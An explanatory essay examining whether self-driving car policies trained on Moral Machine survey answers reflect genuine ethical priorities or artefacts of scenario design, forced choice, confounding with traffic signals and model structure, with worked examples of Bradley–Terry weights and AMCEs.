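# Whether policies learned from human choices encode ethical priorities or artefacts of data and survey design

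## The question and the Moral Machine data

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer fits to data, rather than one a programmer writes by hand. When the data are human choices, researchers show people many cases, record what each person picks, and train a model to pick as they did. This method is attractive where people cannot agree on a written rule, such as when a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident and its software may have to choose whom the car hits.

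Suppose a developer trains a policy on millions of answers about such accidents and finds that it spares pedestrians more often than the car's passengers. This tendency is a priority, meaning that the policy favours one group over another when everything else is equal. Someone, perhaps the developer or a regulator, now has to decide what the priority shows. The respondents may think that people outside the car have a stronger claim to protection. Or the priority may be an artefact, which means that it comes from the scenarios, the questions, the sample or the training and not from what the respondents value. The developer could overrule the public by removing a genuine priority, or put passengers in extra danger for a reason that nobody holds by keeping an artefact.

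### What a visitor to the Moral Machine sees

The best-known collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened on 23 June 2016. Awad and Dsouza, two of its builders, write in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they modelled it on personality quizzes and wanted people to share it. The site crashed half an hour after launch and later spread through Reddit and popular video streamers' channels.

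The visitor sees two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have just failed. In one the car stays on course, and in the other it swerves. Skulls mark the characters who die. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the study that reported the results, includes an example. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it hits a barrier and kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. This is a forced choice because the visitor has only two options and cannot answer "treat both equally".

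On its *Moral Machine* page, the MIT Media Lab describes visitors as outside observers, so nobody answers as the passenger or as the person on the crossing. The scenarios also contain no uncertainty, since the car identifies every character correctly and every predicted death happens. Awad and colleagues concede that this certainty is technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project tractable.

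In many Moral Machine dilemmas, the car is empty and both groups are on foot. Leventhal (2018), in *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?*, a news report for the American broadcaster PBS, wrongly described every question as a choice between the people in the car and the people in front of it. One later analysis used about 12.5 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians, which include no direct comparison of passengers with pedestrians.

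A session consists of 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random. The other twelve cover six traits of the characters, with two dilemmas for each:

- species (humans or pets)
- number
- age
- gender
- physical fitness
- social status

Each group has one to five members drawn from twenty characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The dilemmas also vary in whether the car must swerve to spare a given group, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians (their relation to the vehicle). These three features and the six traits make up the experiment's nine dimensions.

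Under this design, no question outside the random dilemma isolates the choice between passengers and pedestrians. A visitor may have to choose between three women in the car and three men on the crossing, or between two young passengers and three pedestrians, two of them just as young. Analysts therefore have to estimate the effect of being on foot by averaging across answers. This is the method of a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose attributes vary at random and analysts then estimate what each attribute contributes. The Moral Machine, however, varies its attributes at random only within certain constraints.

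At the end of a session, the site shows visitors which characters they spared and sacrificed most, and how much each of the nine dimensions seemed to matter to them compared with the average visitor. By publication, Awad and colleagues had collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and more than 2.3 million people had taken part.

### The nine effects

Awad and colleagues summarised the choices with one number per dimension, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). The AMCE is the change in the probability that a group is spared when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes shown. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine values.

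| Dimension | What respondents favoured | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans over pets | 0.58 |
| Number | more lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Age | the young over the elderly | 0.49 |
| Law | legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 |
| Social status | higher over lower | 0.35 |
| Fitness | the fit over the less fit | 0.16 |
| Gender | women over men | 0.12 |
| Relation to the vehicle | pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
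| Intervention | staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

Sparing pedestrians ranks second from the bottom. Its value of 0.10 means that a group was ten percentage points more likely to be spared on foot than in the car. In a direct choice between pedestrians and passengers, that would be a split of 55 to 45. The equivalent split for age would be roughly 75 to 25.

The sizes also depend on which contrasts the researchers chose. For social status, Awad and colleagues compared only executives with homeless people, which is about as wide a gap as the available characters allow. Comparing doctors with executives might have given a much smaller number. The table therefore ranks nine particular contrasts and is a looser guide to how much people care about status or age in general.

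The analysis drew on 35.2 million decisions, and the standard error of the age effect is 0.0008, so chance is not a serious explanation for any of these effects. But a large sample does not protect against artefacts, because a feature of the scenarios that nudged people towards sparing the pedestrians would affect new respondents in the same way.

The same difficulty affects what looks like the best evidence for the pedestrian preference. When Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their answers (Western, Eastern and Southern), most preferences differed in strength between clusters. Only two appeared equally strong everywhere, the moderate preference for people who cross legally and the weak one for pedestrians. The consistent preference for pedestrians could be a modest conviction held worldwide, or a quirk of the questionnaire, since the same generator produced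 the scenarios for every country.

An average of 0.10 could also come from very different populations. Nearly everyone might lean slightly towards the pedestrians, or one visitor in ten might always spare them while the other nine ignore whether people are in the car. Both would give the same figure in a direct choice between passengers and pedestrians. Some visitors probably do always spare the pedestrians, since Awad and Dsouza found Reddit users who proposed a flat rule that passengers should take on the risk.

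### From answers to policies

Awad and Dsouza, two of the Moral Machine's builders, write that they wanted to start a conversation with moral philosophers and others about what people expect of autonomous vehicles. They say they were not prescribing the use of the data to train real vehicles to make ethical decisions. In the published study, Awad and colleagues hold that the public's preferences should not necessarily be the "primary arbiter" of policy, although people's willingness to buy the cars and tolerate them on the roads will depend on the rules the cars follow.

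In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small neural network on Moral Machine answers. It picks the same outcome as the human respondent 77% of the time. They then generated 20,000 artificial scenarios and estimated how much the presence of each character moved the network's choice, with group size held constant. A pregnant woman raised the probability that the network would favour her group by 0.12, a baby in a stroller raised it by 0.11, and a criminal lowered it by 0.10. The network learned this ranking from the answers without anyone specifying it.

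*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) moves closer to collective decisions. It fits one preference model for each of 137 countries and treats the countries as voters. Each country approves or rejects a candidate policy based on how often the two agree.

The averages have also become a benchmark for language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores models by the distance between their nine effects and the human ones from the original experiment. A model that treated passengers and pedestrians exactly alike would get a worse score for it. If the pedestrian preference is an artefact, models score better by reproducing it.

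Training on human judgements does not require data on this scale. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, used feedback from two raters to train a driving policy for 200 collision scenarios. The researchers had meant the policy to minimise casualties, but they concluded that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice instead and that the policy had learned this preference.

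### What "the policy values pedestrians" can mean

The sentence can be read as a claim about behaviour, about the respondents, or about what is right. People easily move from one claim to another, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

As a claim about behaviour, "the policy favours pedestrians" means that the policy spares people more often when they are on foot than when they are in the car, with other features held fixed. A matched-pair test can check this. The tester gives the policy two scenarios that differ in only one feature, here whether a group is inside or outside the car, and looks for a change in its choices. The test needs no human respondents.

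The claim that a learned policy encodes an ethical priority can be about the respondents. It then means that the people whose choices trained the policy hold the preference stably and endorse it. They would choose the same way next month or under a different wording, and if shown the inferred priority, they would agree that it should guide the machine.

As a claim about justification, it means that a car ought to give pedestrians this advantage.

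The claim about behaviour can be true while the claim about the respondents is false. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, fitted a simple choice model to the dilemmas with an empty car. It gave each character a value and added penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve. One dilemma set a pregnant woman crossing illegally in the car's path against a cat crossing legally on the other side. About 78% of respondents saved the woman. The model predicted 41%, so a policy that followed it would reliably spare the cat. A matched-pair test would confirm that the policy penalises illegal crossing. The two penalties summarise the data fairly well on average, but together they produce a verdict that few people accept when the choice is between a human and an animal. A more flexible neural network, trained on the same answers,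 predicted 80%.

Respondents can also hold a preference that is not justified. The preference for sparing the young is among the strongest in the data, and it conflicts with the rules that a German government commission on automated driving issued in 2017. Awad and colleagues report that Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age. Even if every respondent, after careful thought, confirmed the wish to save the young first, that alone would not make the rule mistaken. Someone would still have to argue that age is a fair ground for deciding who dies. The philosopher John Harris, whose attack on the experiment Paulo and colleagues discuss, compares the exercise to settling whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues reply that majorities do not guarantee moral truth, but neither do individual judgements, including those of moral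 philosophers.

A priority may be right even if the survey does not support it. The German guidelines also state that parties who help to create a traffic risk must not sacrifice uninvolved parties. On one reading, this favours pedestrians over people who chose to travel by car. The strength of that argument does not depend on the Moral Machine data.

### Where an artefact can enter

Between a person's values and a trained policy lie five stages, and each can create a priority, enlarge it or hide it.

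- Scenarios: in the Moral Machine only pedestrians can break a traffic law, so a crude comparison of all pedestrians with all passengers mixes the effect of the law with the effect of being on foot.
- Question: a visitor who would treat both groups alike still has to click on one of two pictures.
- Respondents: people who enjoy an online quiz may want something different from the people who will ride in the cars or cross in front of them.
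- Model: a formula that is too simple can combine several real preferences into one that hardly anybody has, as happened with the cat.
- Training: when developers train a policy on scores that a model has learned from human comparisons, the raters' quirks and the model's errors can both end up in the policy.

Errors from the early stages are hard to correct later, because the model receives only the clicks. A click for the pedestrians looks the same in the data whether the visitor believed that passengers should bear the risk, wanted to save a child who happened to be on the crossing, or had no view and picked a side.

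## How a model turns choices into weights

Researchers turn millions of clicks into a rule that a car could follow by describing both groups by their features and assigning each feature a number, called a weight. They choose the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. A learned policy's preference for pedestrians usually starts as one of these weights.

### From a click to a probability

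In one dilemma, a woman and a boy are on a crossing without traffic lights, and a man and a woman are in the car. A visitor chooses to spare the pedestrians. The researcher first represents each group as a feature vector, a list of numbers that records whether the group is on foot and how many people of each kind it contains.

| Feature | Pedestrians | Passengers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 1 | 0 | +1 |
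| Men | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Women | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boys | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The model scores each group by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the woman on the crossing and the woman in the car cancel out, whatever weight women have.

The Bradley–Terry model then turns the difference into a probability. If the groups A and B have the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that a respondent spares A is

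$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

When two groups have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring group's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The curve flattens towards the ends, so a small increase in a group's score changes many answers when the choice is close and very few when one group is already far ahead.

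The original Bradley–Terry model gives each option a separate score. An option that nobody has compared then gets a score of zero, as Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*. This makes the original model unworkable for the Moral Machine, which can generate about 26 million different dilemmas even without the fully random ones. A model that computes scores from features can score groups that no respondent has seen, but the researcher has to assume that a feature adds the same amount to the score wherever it appears.

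### Fitting the weights

The usual way to find the weights is maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the observed answers most probable. In an invented example, 100 respondents each choose between sparing two men on foot and two men in the car, and 55 spare the pedestrians. The two groups differ only in whether they are on foot, so there is only one weight to find. For each candidate weight, the computer adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the respondents' answers. A weight of 0 gives −69.3, a weight of 0.2 gives −68.8, and a weight of 1.0 gives −76.3. The total is highest when the weight is the logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2.

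The totals for 0 and 0.2 are so close that 100 answers cannot rule out a weight of zero. If a million answers split the same way, the gap would be 10,000 times as large.

With many features, the computer adjusts all the weights together. Each choice raises the weights of features more common in the spared group and lowers the weights of those more common in the other group. The changes are larger if the current weights made that choice look improbable. In the dilemma with the woman and the boy, the click raises the weights for being on foot and for boys, and lowers the weight for men. The visitor may have cared only about the boy. Other dilemmas have to separate the effect of being on foot from that of being a child, which they can do only if the two do not usually go together.

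Fageot and colleagues show that choosing an option can lower that option's own score. If a respondent spares one man and lets two men die, the spared group has one man fewer than the other group, so the model lowers the weight for men, which also lowers the score of the man who was spared. The model guarantees only that his score rises relative to the other group's. A weight therefore summarises comparisons, and it can poorly describe what any respondent thought about the people in the picture.

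### How a weight differs from an AMCE

The nine effects that Awad and colleagues published are AMCEs, and they did not need a Bradley–Terry model to estimate them. Written as a formula, in line with the definition in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), the effect of being on foot is

$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_z p(z)\,\big[P(\text{spare} \mid \text{on foot}, z) - P(\text{spare} \mid \text{in the car}, z)\big]$$

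where $z$ stands for everything else in the dilemma and $p(z)$ for how often that combination comes up. In the example with the four men, respondents spare a group 55% of the time when it is on foot and 45% of the time when it is in the car. The effect is +0.10, and the weight behind it is 0.2.

The two numbers agree this closely only because nothing else differs between the groups. The model assumes that a weight is the same in every dilemma, but an AMCE depends on the mix of dilemmas in the survey. Suppose one group always had three more people than the other, with the pedestrians being the larger group half the time and the passengers the other half. Suppose also that each life had a weight of 1.0 and being on foot kept its weight of 0.2. Respondents would then spare the pedestrians 96.1% of the time when they are the larger group and 5.7% of the time when they are the smaller one. The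 average is 50.9%, so the AMCE falls from +0.10 to about +0.02, even though the respondents' values have not changed.

Something similar happens in the real data. Awad and colleagues report in their supplementary material that they later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, but kept them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal representation would halve the effects of five traits, including age and gender, and increase the effects of the law, of swerving and of the relation to the vehicle. The published effect of 0.10 for sparing pedestrians over passengers therefore comes from dilemmas in which the groups nearly always differed in some other trait too. If the groups were otherwise alike, the split would probably be wider than 55 to 45.

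An average can also hide a preference that changes with the circumstances. *Total Variation Floodgate for Variable Importance Inference in Classification* (2023) notes that the AMCE may fail to capture interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. If pedestrians had an advantage of 0.30 over a car full of adults and a disadvantage of 0.10 against a car with a child in it, and the survey showed both kinds of car equally often, the AMCE would again be 0.10.

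A developer can add up a model's weights to get a decision in any dilemma, which AMCEs do not allow. For example, AMCEs of ten percentage points for being on foot and twelve for being a woman do not determine what the car should do when a man is on the crossing and a woman is in the car.

### What a policy does with a small weight

A weight of 0.2 predicts that respondents will spare the pedestrians in 55 of 100 otherwise equal dilemmas. A policy usually just takes the option with the higher score. The pedestrians' score is 0.2 higher in all 100 dilemmas, so the policy spares them every time, even though the model predicts that respondents would spare them in only 55.

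In a tie, the size of the weight doesn't affect the policy's choice. A weight of 0.02, which corresponds to a split of 50.5 to 49.5, produces the same behaviour as a weight of 2.0, which corresponds to 88 to 12. Small artefacts therefore deserve attention. If respondents are indifferent, and some detail of the drawings leads one person in 200 to switch from saving the passengers to saving the pedestrians, the policy will sacrifice the passengers every time the groups are otherwise equal.

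A developer could instead let the car spare the pedestrians at random 55% of the time. That would reproduce the split in the answers, but it would score worse on the usual test, which is how often a policy matches human choices. In a tie, a policy that always spares the pedestrians agrees with 55% of the answers. The random policy agrees with only 50.5%, because its random pick often differs from the respondent's. So anyone who selects policies by this test will select the one that always spares the pedestrians.

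Outside ties, other weights can override the pedestrian weight. With an invented weight of 1.0 per life, the model gives the following results:

| Pedestrians | Passengers | Pedestrians' lead in score | Predicted share who spare the pedestrians | Group the policy spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +0.2 | 55% | pedestrians |
| 3 | 2 | +1.2 | 77% | pedestrians |
| 2 | 3 | −0.8 | 31% | passengers |
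| 1 | 5 | −3.8 | 2% | passengers |

Being on foot counts for a fifth of a life in this model, so one extra passenger is enough to reverse a decision to save the pedestrians. The policy would let three passengers die to save two pedestrians only if being on foot counted for more than a whole life, which would require choices between equal groups to split more than 73 to 27 in the pedestrians' favour. A regulator who tested the policy only on groups of different sizes would find no sign that it favours pedestrians.

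Small weights can also offset each other. Suppose being a woman has a weight of 0.24. With one man on the crossing and one woman in the car, her score is 0.04 higher than his. Respondents would be almost evenly divided, but the policy would save the woman every time.

### Two systems that learn from Moral Machine answers

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a policy from 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, whom they treated as voters. They described each option by 22 features: the number of each of the twenty character types, the legal status of the crossing, and the relation to the vehicle. A 23rd feature, the total number of characters, follows from the counts. They estimated a separate set of weights for each voter by maximum likelihood, then averaged the weights across voters. In a new dilemma, the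 car takes the option with the highest score under the average weights.

Their probability formula is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which works like Bradley–Terry but uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve. In their system, a pedestrian weight of 0.2 would mean a split of 58 to 42. The two kinds of model have slightly different scales, so one cannot compare their weights without converting them first.

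This system distinguishes passengers from pedestrians by a single feature that applies to the whole group. The feature lets the policy favour pedestrians, but Noothigattu and colleagues do not report its weight, so readers cannot tell how strongly the policy favours them or how often the feature decides the outcome.

The headline accuracy of 98.2% that Noothigattu and colleagues report measures how often two ways of combining the voters' models agree, not how often the system predicts human choices. They took 3,000 test dilemmas and compared the option that the average weights pick with the option that would win if the individual voters' models voted. The two methods agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with a vote among the models, but this is not evidence that the models describe the voters well.

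The weights learned for an individual voter may not reflect that voter's priorities. The average voter made about 14 choices, but the model has 23 features, so many different sets of weights will usually fit a voter's answers perfectly. In a simulation with only ten features, where the researchers knew the true weights, models trained on 30 choices per voter picked the right winner among five options 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, this fell to 74.6%. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and believe that much of the noise cancels out over so many voters. That is a good argument for random errors, but it does not apply to an artefact that pushes all voters in the same direction.

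They also defend always taking the top-scoring option. They prove that, under their model, this option is a winner under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never makes an option do worse because it gained support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. With two options the result is ordinary majority rule, and democracies settle many questions by narrower margins than 55 to 45. But the theorem takes the weights as given, so a narrow majority wins whether it reflects the voters' convictions or was produced by the questionnaire.

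The news site The Outline asked Ariel Procaccia, one of the system's designers, what the system would do in particular cases. According to the article, *What would the average human do?*, the system will kill a criminal rather than someone who is not one, and a homeless person rather than someone with a home, when it must choose between them. The answers include no percentages, as expected from a policy that always chooses the higher-scoring option. Procaccia described the system as a proof of concept that is not ready for deployment.

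Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, wanted to learn more from each person's few answers. They start with 24 entries, which cover the twenty characters and factors such as being a passenger or crossing on red, and translate them into 18 more abstract dimensions. A female doctor, for example, counts as female and as a doctor, so a choice about her also provides information about other women and doctors. The weights on these dimensions add up to a score, and the logistic formula turns the difference between scores into a probability.

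Kim and colleagues' model is hierarchical: it estimates weights for a group, such as a country, and for each person in it at the same time, and assumes that individuals' weights scatter around the group's. It also estimates which weights tend to go together, so that someone who strongly favours babies will probably favour pregnant women too. They tested the model on people who had completed a full session, training it on eight answers from each person and checking its predictions against the other five. The predictions improved steadily as the number of people grew from 4 to 128, but adding people made no difference when they modelled each person separately.

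If a person's eight answers contain little information about passengers, the model borrows the group's weight to fill the gap. A figure labelled as that person's preference for pedestrians may then mostly reflect other people's answers.

In this model too, being a passenger is one entry in the list, and the text doesn't give its weight. But the entries are counts, so three pedestrians who cross on red appear as a 3. If the passenger entry works the same way, the advantage of being on foot grows with the size of the group, unlike in the system of Noothigattu and colleagues. With the invented weight of 0.2, five pedestrians against five passengers would get 55% of the choices if the weight applies once per group, and 73% if it applies once per person. The researcher, not the respondents, decides which applies when encoding the data.

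Kim and colleagues also looked at how long 1,727 American respondents took to answer. People took longer when the model's prediction was close to 50%, which suggests that they find those choices difficult. A policy that always picks the option with the higher score treats these choices the same as easy ones.

### What a simple weighted model misses

All of these models assume that a feature adds the same amount in every case. That assumption failed with the pregnant woman and the cat. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses a neural network to guide a systematic search for such failures.

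In a large dataset, the dilemmas where a simple model's predictions are furthest from the data mostly reflect noise, so they are a poor guide to improving the model. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 respondents let four humans die to save a dog and three cats. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, and in those only 11% to 26% of respondents sacrificed the humans. The 99.4% figure is almost certainly a fluke or a fault in the data, and changing the model to explain it would make the model worse.

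Their argument can be put in one line. If $y$ is the data, $f$ the true pattern behind it, $g$ the simple model and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, then

$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

The gap between the simple model and the data thus contains the model's real mistakes plus noise. A neural network trained on enough data comes close to $f$, so comparing the simple model with the network's predictions removes most of the noise. The researcher finds the dilemmas with the largest remaining gaps, works out what they have in common, adds a feature for it to the simple model and repeats. Agrawal and colleagues call this scientific regret minimization, because it penalises the simple model only for avoidable errors.

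They applied it to 15.2 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. The table gives the share of choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weights for characters only | 71.9% |
| Adding penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% |
| Adding contrasts such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| After three more rounds, with interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
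| Looking up the majority's answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is roughly the ceiling, because respondents disagree with each other and no model can match both sides.

The simple model missed some judgements about who deserves blame. When a boy was crossing illegally in the car's path, 64% of Moral Machine respondents spared him rather than an elderly man, but only 52% spared the boy's side when each side also had an adult. A model that adds up weights must make the same prediction in both cases, because the extra adults cancel out. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who breaks the rules alone but not an adult who does so with a child.

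The improved model gave humans a large bonus over animals, but it failed whenever the human was a criminal, so the researchers added an exception. They checked this in a preregistered experiment with new participants. When the car was heading for a person who was crossing legally, 88% of participants saved a homeless man rather than a dog, but only 65% saved a criminal.

Adding such features also changes the other weights. In the final model, a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, although the model favours humans. That preference is in separate features, the largest of which has a weight of 1.034. An alternative model by the same researchers, without those features, gives a man 0.692 and a dog 0.152, and its accuracy is only one percentage point lower. The weight on a group is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model's other features.

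When a model omits an interaction, its effect can appear as a weight on a group. Suppose respondents have no general preference for pedestrians but feel that a child on the road deserves more protection than a child in a car. When the pedestrians and the passengers each include one child and one adult, respondents spare the pedestrians 60% of the time. When everyone is an adult, they split evenly. A survey shows both kinds of dilemma equally often, so respondents spare the pedestrians 55% of the time overall. In a model with one weight for children and one for being on foot, the child weight cancels out because both groups have the same number of children, and the pedestrian weight comes out at 0.2 to fit the overall split. The policy then always sacrifices adult passengers to save adult pedestrians, although respondents were indifferent between them. A model with an extra feature for children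 on foot would give that feature a weight of 0.4 and being on foot a weight of zero.

### Why accuracy cannot tell a priority from an artefact

In the example with the children, both models predict 55% of the choices correctly. The model without the interaction always picks the pedestrians, and is right 60% of the time when there are children and 50% of the time when there are none. The better model also picks the pedestrians when there are children, and can do no better than chance when there are none. Their accuracy is the same because it depends only on which option each model rates as more likely. With enough answers, a finer measure such as the likelihood would distinguish them.

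Accuracy is also insensitive to weak preferences in general. In the example with a weight of 1.0 per life, deleting the pedestrian weight changes the model's choice only when the groups are equal in size. If one dilemma in ten is a tie, replacing a rule that always saves the pedestrians with a coin toss lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point, but it reduces the passengers' risk of death in those ties from 100% to 50%.

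The more basic problem is that researchers normally train a model on most of a survey's choices and test it on the rest, so any quirk of the survey is present in both parts. In the Moral Machine, for example, a large concrete barrier marks the outcome in which the passengers die. Suppose something about this drawing led some people to spare the pedestrians. A model that learned the resulting preference would score better on the remaining answers than a model that ignored it, because those respondents saw the same barrier.

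A neural network does not help separate ethical priorities from artefacts of the survey, because it separates patterns from noise and both are patterns. Agrawal and colleagues cite medical image models that had learned information specific to particular hospitals instead of signs of disease. They argue that researchers can keep such artefacts out by inspecting each new feature. That works if the artefact looks strange, but a preference for pedestrians produced by the survey would look like a sensible moral principle, so researchers would probably miss it by inspection alone.

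New experiments are a stronger check, but their strength depends on what they change. Agrawal and colleagues recruited 2,086 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and again found a penalty for criminals, though the percentages differed. In one case, 65% of the new participants saved the criminal from the car, compared with 50% of Moral Machine visitors. The researchers made the dilemmas with the Moral Machine website's own design tool and again offered only two options, so any effect of the pictures or the forced choice would have carried over. They did not analyse the nine dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, which they had included only for variety.

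## Features that vary together in the scenarios

When two features usually appear together, a model can attribute the effect of one to the other, a problem statisticians call confounding. In the Moral Machine, only pedestrians have traffic lights, so disapproval of people who cross on red can show up in the data as a preference for passengers. How much this confounding affects a trained policy depends on how the website combined the features and on whether and how the analyst corrected for it.

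### How the website builds a dilemma

In their supplementary material, Awad and colleagues describe the program that generates the dilemmas. Except in the one random dilemma per session, the program picks one of the six character traits and fills the two sides with characters who differ in that trait. For gender, it draws one to five matched pairs, such as a female doctor and a male doctor, and puts the women on one side and the men on the other. For age and fitness, it also uses pairs of the same gender, so a boy's counterpart is a man or an elderly man. For species, it pairs a pet with any of the eighteen human characters. For number, it gives both sides the same characters, then adds up to four more to one side.

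In the gender dilemmas, every female doctor has a male counterpart, so a preference for women cannot come from their jobs. Characters in the status dilemmas are not matched this way. The program draws them from three levels: criminals and homeless people at the bottom, ordinary men and women in the middle, and doctors, executives and pregnant women at the top. A criminal can therefore face a pregnant woman, and the two differ in much more than status. A policy trained on all the answers learns from such dilemmas, whereas Awad and colleagues excluded them when estimating the published status effect, although they report that including them gives a similar result.

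The age pairs include small gaps, such as a boy against a man or a man against an elderly man, as well as large ones. So the effect of 0.49 for sparing "the young over the elderly" is better read as a preference for the younger side.

Once the characters are in place, the program sets the three structural features independently of who the characters are. There are two options for which side dies if the car stays on course, three for who is in the car (one group, the other group or nobody), and three for the signals (none, a green light or a red light). When both groups are on foot and there are signals, one group has green and the other red. Each of the 1,421,927 combinations of characters therefore has 18 versions, for a total of about 26 million scenarios.

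Awad and colleagues ruled out some combinations, mostly because they would look unrealistic:

- Passengers never have a signal, since they do not decide how to cross.
- Passengers never face other passengers, which would require a second car.
- One option is always to stay on course, and the other is always to swerve.
- Outside the random dilemmas, the two groups nearly always differ in the chosen trait, so the gender dilemmas set women against men and hardly ever against women.

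They also chose to show dilemmas without signals more often than dilemmas with them.

### What the traffic light does to the pedestrian estimate

Awad and colleagues state that comparing all pedestrians with all passengers would give a biased estimate, even though who is on foot and what colour the light is are both random. Pedestrians can gain sympathy by crossing on green or lose it by crossing on red, but passengers cannot.

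To see how large the bias can be, suppose respondents choose between passengers and pedestrians who are otherwise alike, and their answers depend on the light.

| Pedestrians' signal | Respondents who spare the pedestrians | Effect of being on foot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | +0.10 |
| Green | 75% | +0.50 |
| Red | 30% | −0.40 |

In one survey, half the dilemmas have no signal, a quarter have a green light and a quarter have a red light. Across all of them, the share of respondents who spare the pedestrians is

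$$0.50 \times 0.55 + 0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.5375$$

The pedestrians survive in 53.75% of cases and the passengers in the other 46.25%, so the pooled effect is +0.075. In another survey, 20% of the dilemmas have no signal, 20% have a green signal and 60% have a red one. The pedestrians survive in 44% of cases in that survey, so the pooled effect is −0.12.

The respondents hold the same views in both surveys, and both surveys assign the lights at random. An analyst who pooled each survey's answers would still report a preference for pedestrians in the survey with few red lights and for passengers in the survey with many. A policy with a single weight for being on foot would learn a weight of about +0.15 from the first survey and −0.24 from the second. In an otherwise equal dilemma, it would always save the pedestrians if trained on the first survey and the passengers if trained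 on the second.

Awad and colleagues remove the bias by comparing pedestrians with passengers only where there is no signal. In the example, this gives +0.10 in both surveys. They also leave out dilemmas in which both groups are on foot. In those, one group always lives and the other dies, so pedestrians survive half the time whatever respondents choose. If the three arrangements of passengers and pedestrians came up equally often, including these dilemmas would shrink the effect by a quarter. To measure the effect of the law, they compare green with red only where both groups are on foot.

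For most other features they use all the dilemmas and weight each answer by the inverse of the probability of its type of signal, because some types come up more often than others. If half the dilemmas have no signal and a quarter have each colour, an answer given without a signal gets a weight of 2 and the others get a weight of 4. If respondents favour women by 0.16 where there is no signal and by 0.08 where there is one, the plain average is 0.12 and the weighted average is about 0.11.

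A developer who trains a policy on the raw answers has to make a similar correction through the choice of features. In the example, a model with separate features for green and red gives being on foot the correct weight of 0.2 in both surveys. A model with one feature for crossing on red, and none for green, treats a green light the same as no light. The weight for being on foot then includes the sympathy for people who cross on green, and rises to 0.48 in the survey with few red lights and 0.62 in the other. The developer would believe that the model had controlled for the law, even though the weight for being on foot had more than doubled.

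An estimate from dilemmas without signals, even if correct, applies only to such dilemmas. In the example, +0.10 does not describe what respondents want at a junction with lights, where they strongly favour pedestrians if they are crossing on green and passengers if the pedestrians are crossing on red. The estimate may also partly reflect the law. The Moral Machine shows every pedestrian on a zebra crossing, where drivers in many countries must give way even without a signal. Respondents who care only about right of way would spare these pedestrians, and the analysis would count their answers as a preference for pedestrians.

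### How the pairings affect the ranking

Awad and colleagues expected five of the character effects to halve if dilemmas between similar groups were as common as the others. They thought it would be unfair to compare the nine effects on that basis.

The published gender effect of 0.12 means that women survive 56% of the time when they face men. Suppose that half of all groups now face a group of the same gender. One of the two groups must die, so the groups in these dilemmas survive 50% of the time on average. Across both kinds of dilemma, women survive 53% of the time and men 47%, so the effect halves to 0.06 even though respondents' preferences between women and men have not changed.

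The effect of number would stay the same, because a larger group can only face a smaller one. The three structural effects would rise, because when the groups are alike, respondents have little to base a choice on except who is on foot, who is crossing legally and whether the car must swerve. Applying these expectations to the published values changes the order of the effects.

| Dimension | Published effect | If half the pairs were alike |
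|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Law | 0.35 | above 0.35 |
| Species | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Age | 0.49 | about 0.25 |
| Social status | 0.35 | about 0.18 |
| Relation to the vehicle | 0.10 | above 0.10 |
| Fitness | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Intervention | 0.06 | above 0.06 |
| Gender | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Sparing humans over pets would fall from first place to third, and sparing pedestrians would climb from eighth to sixth, ahead of fitness and gender.

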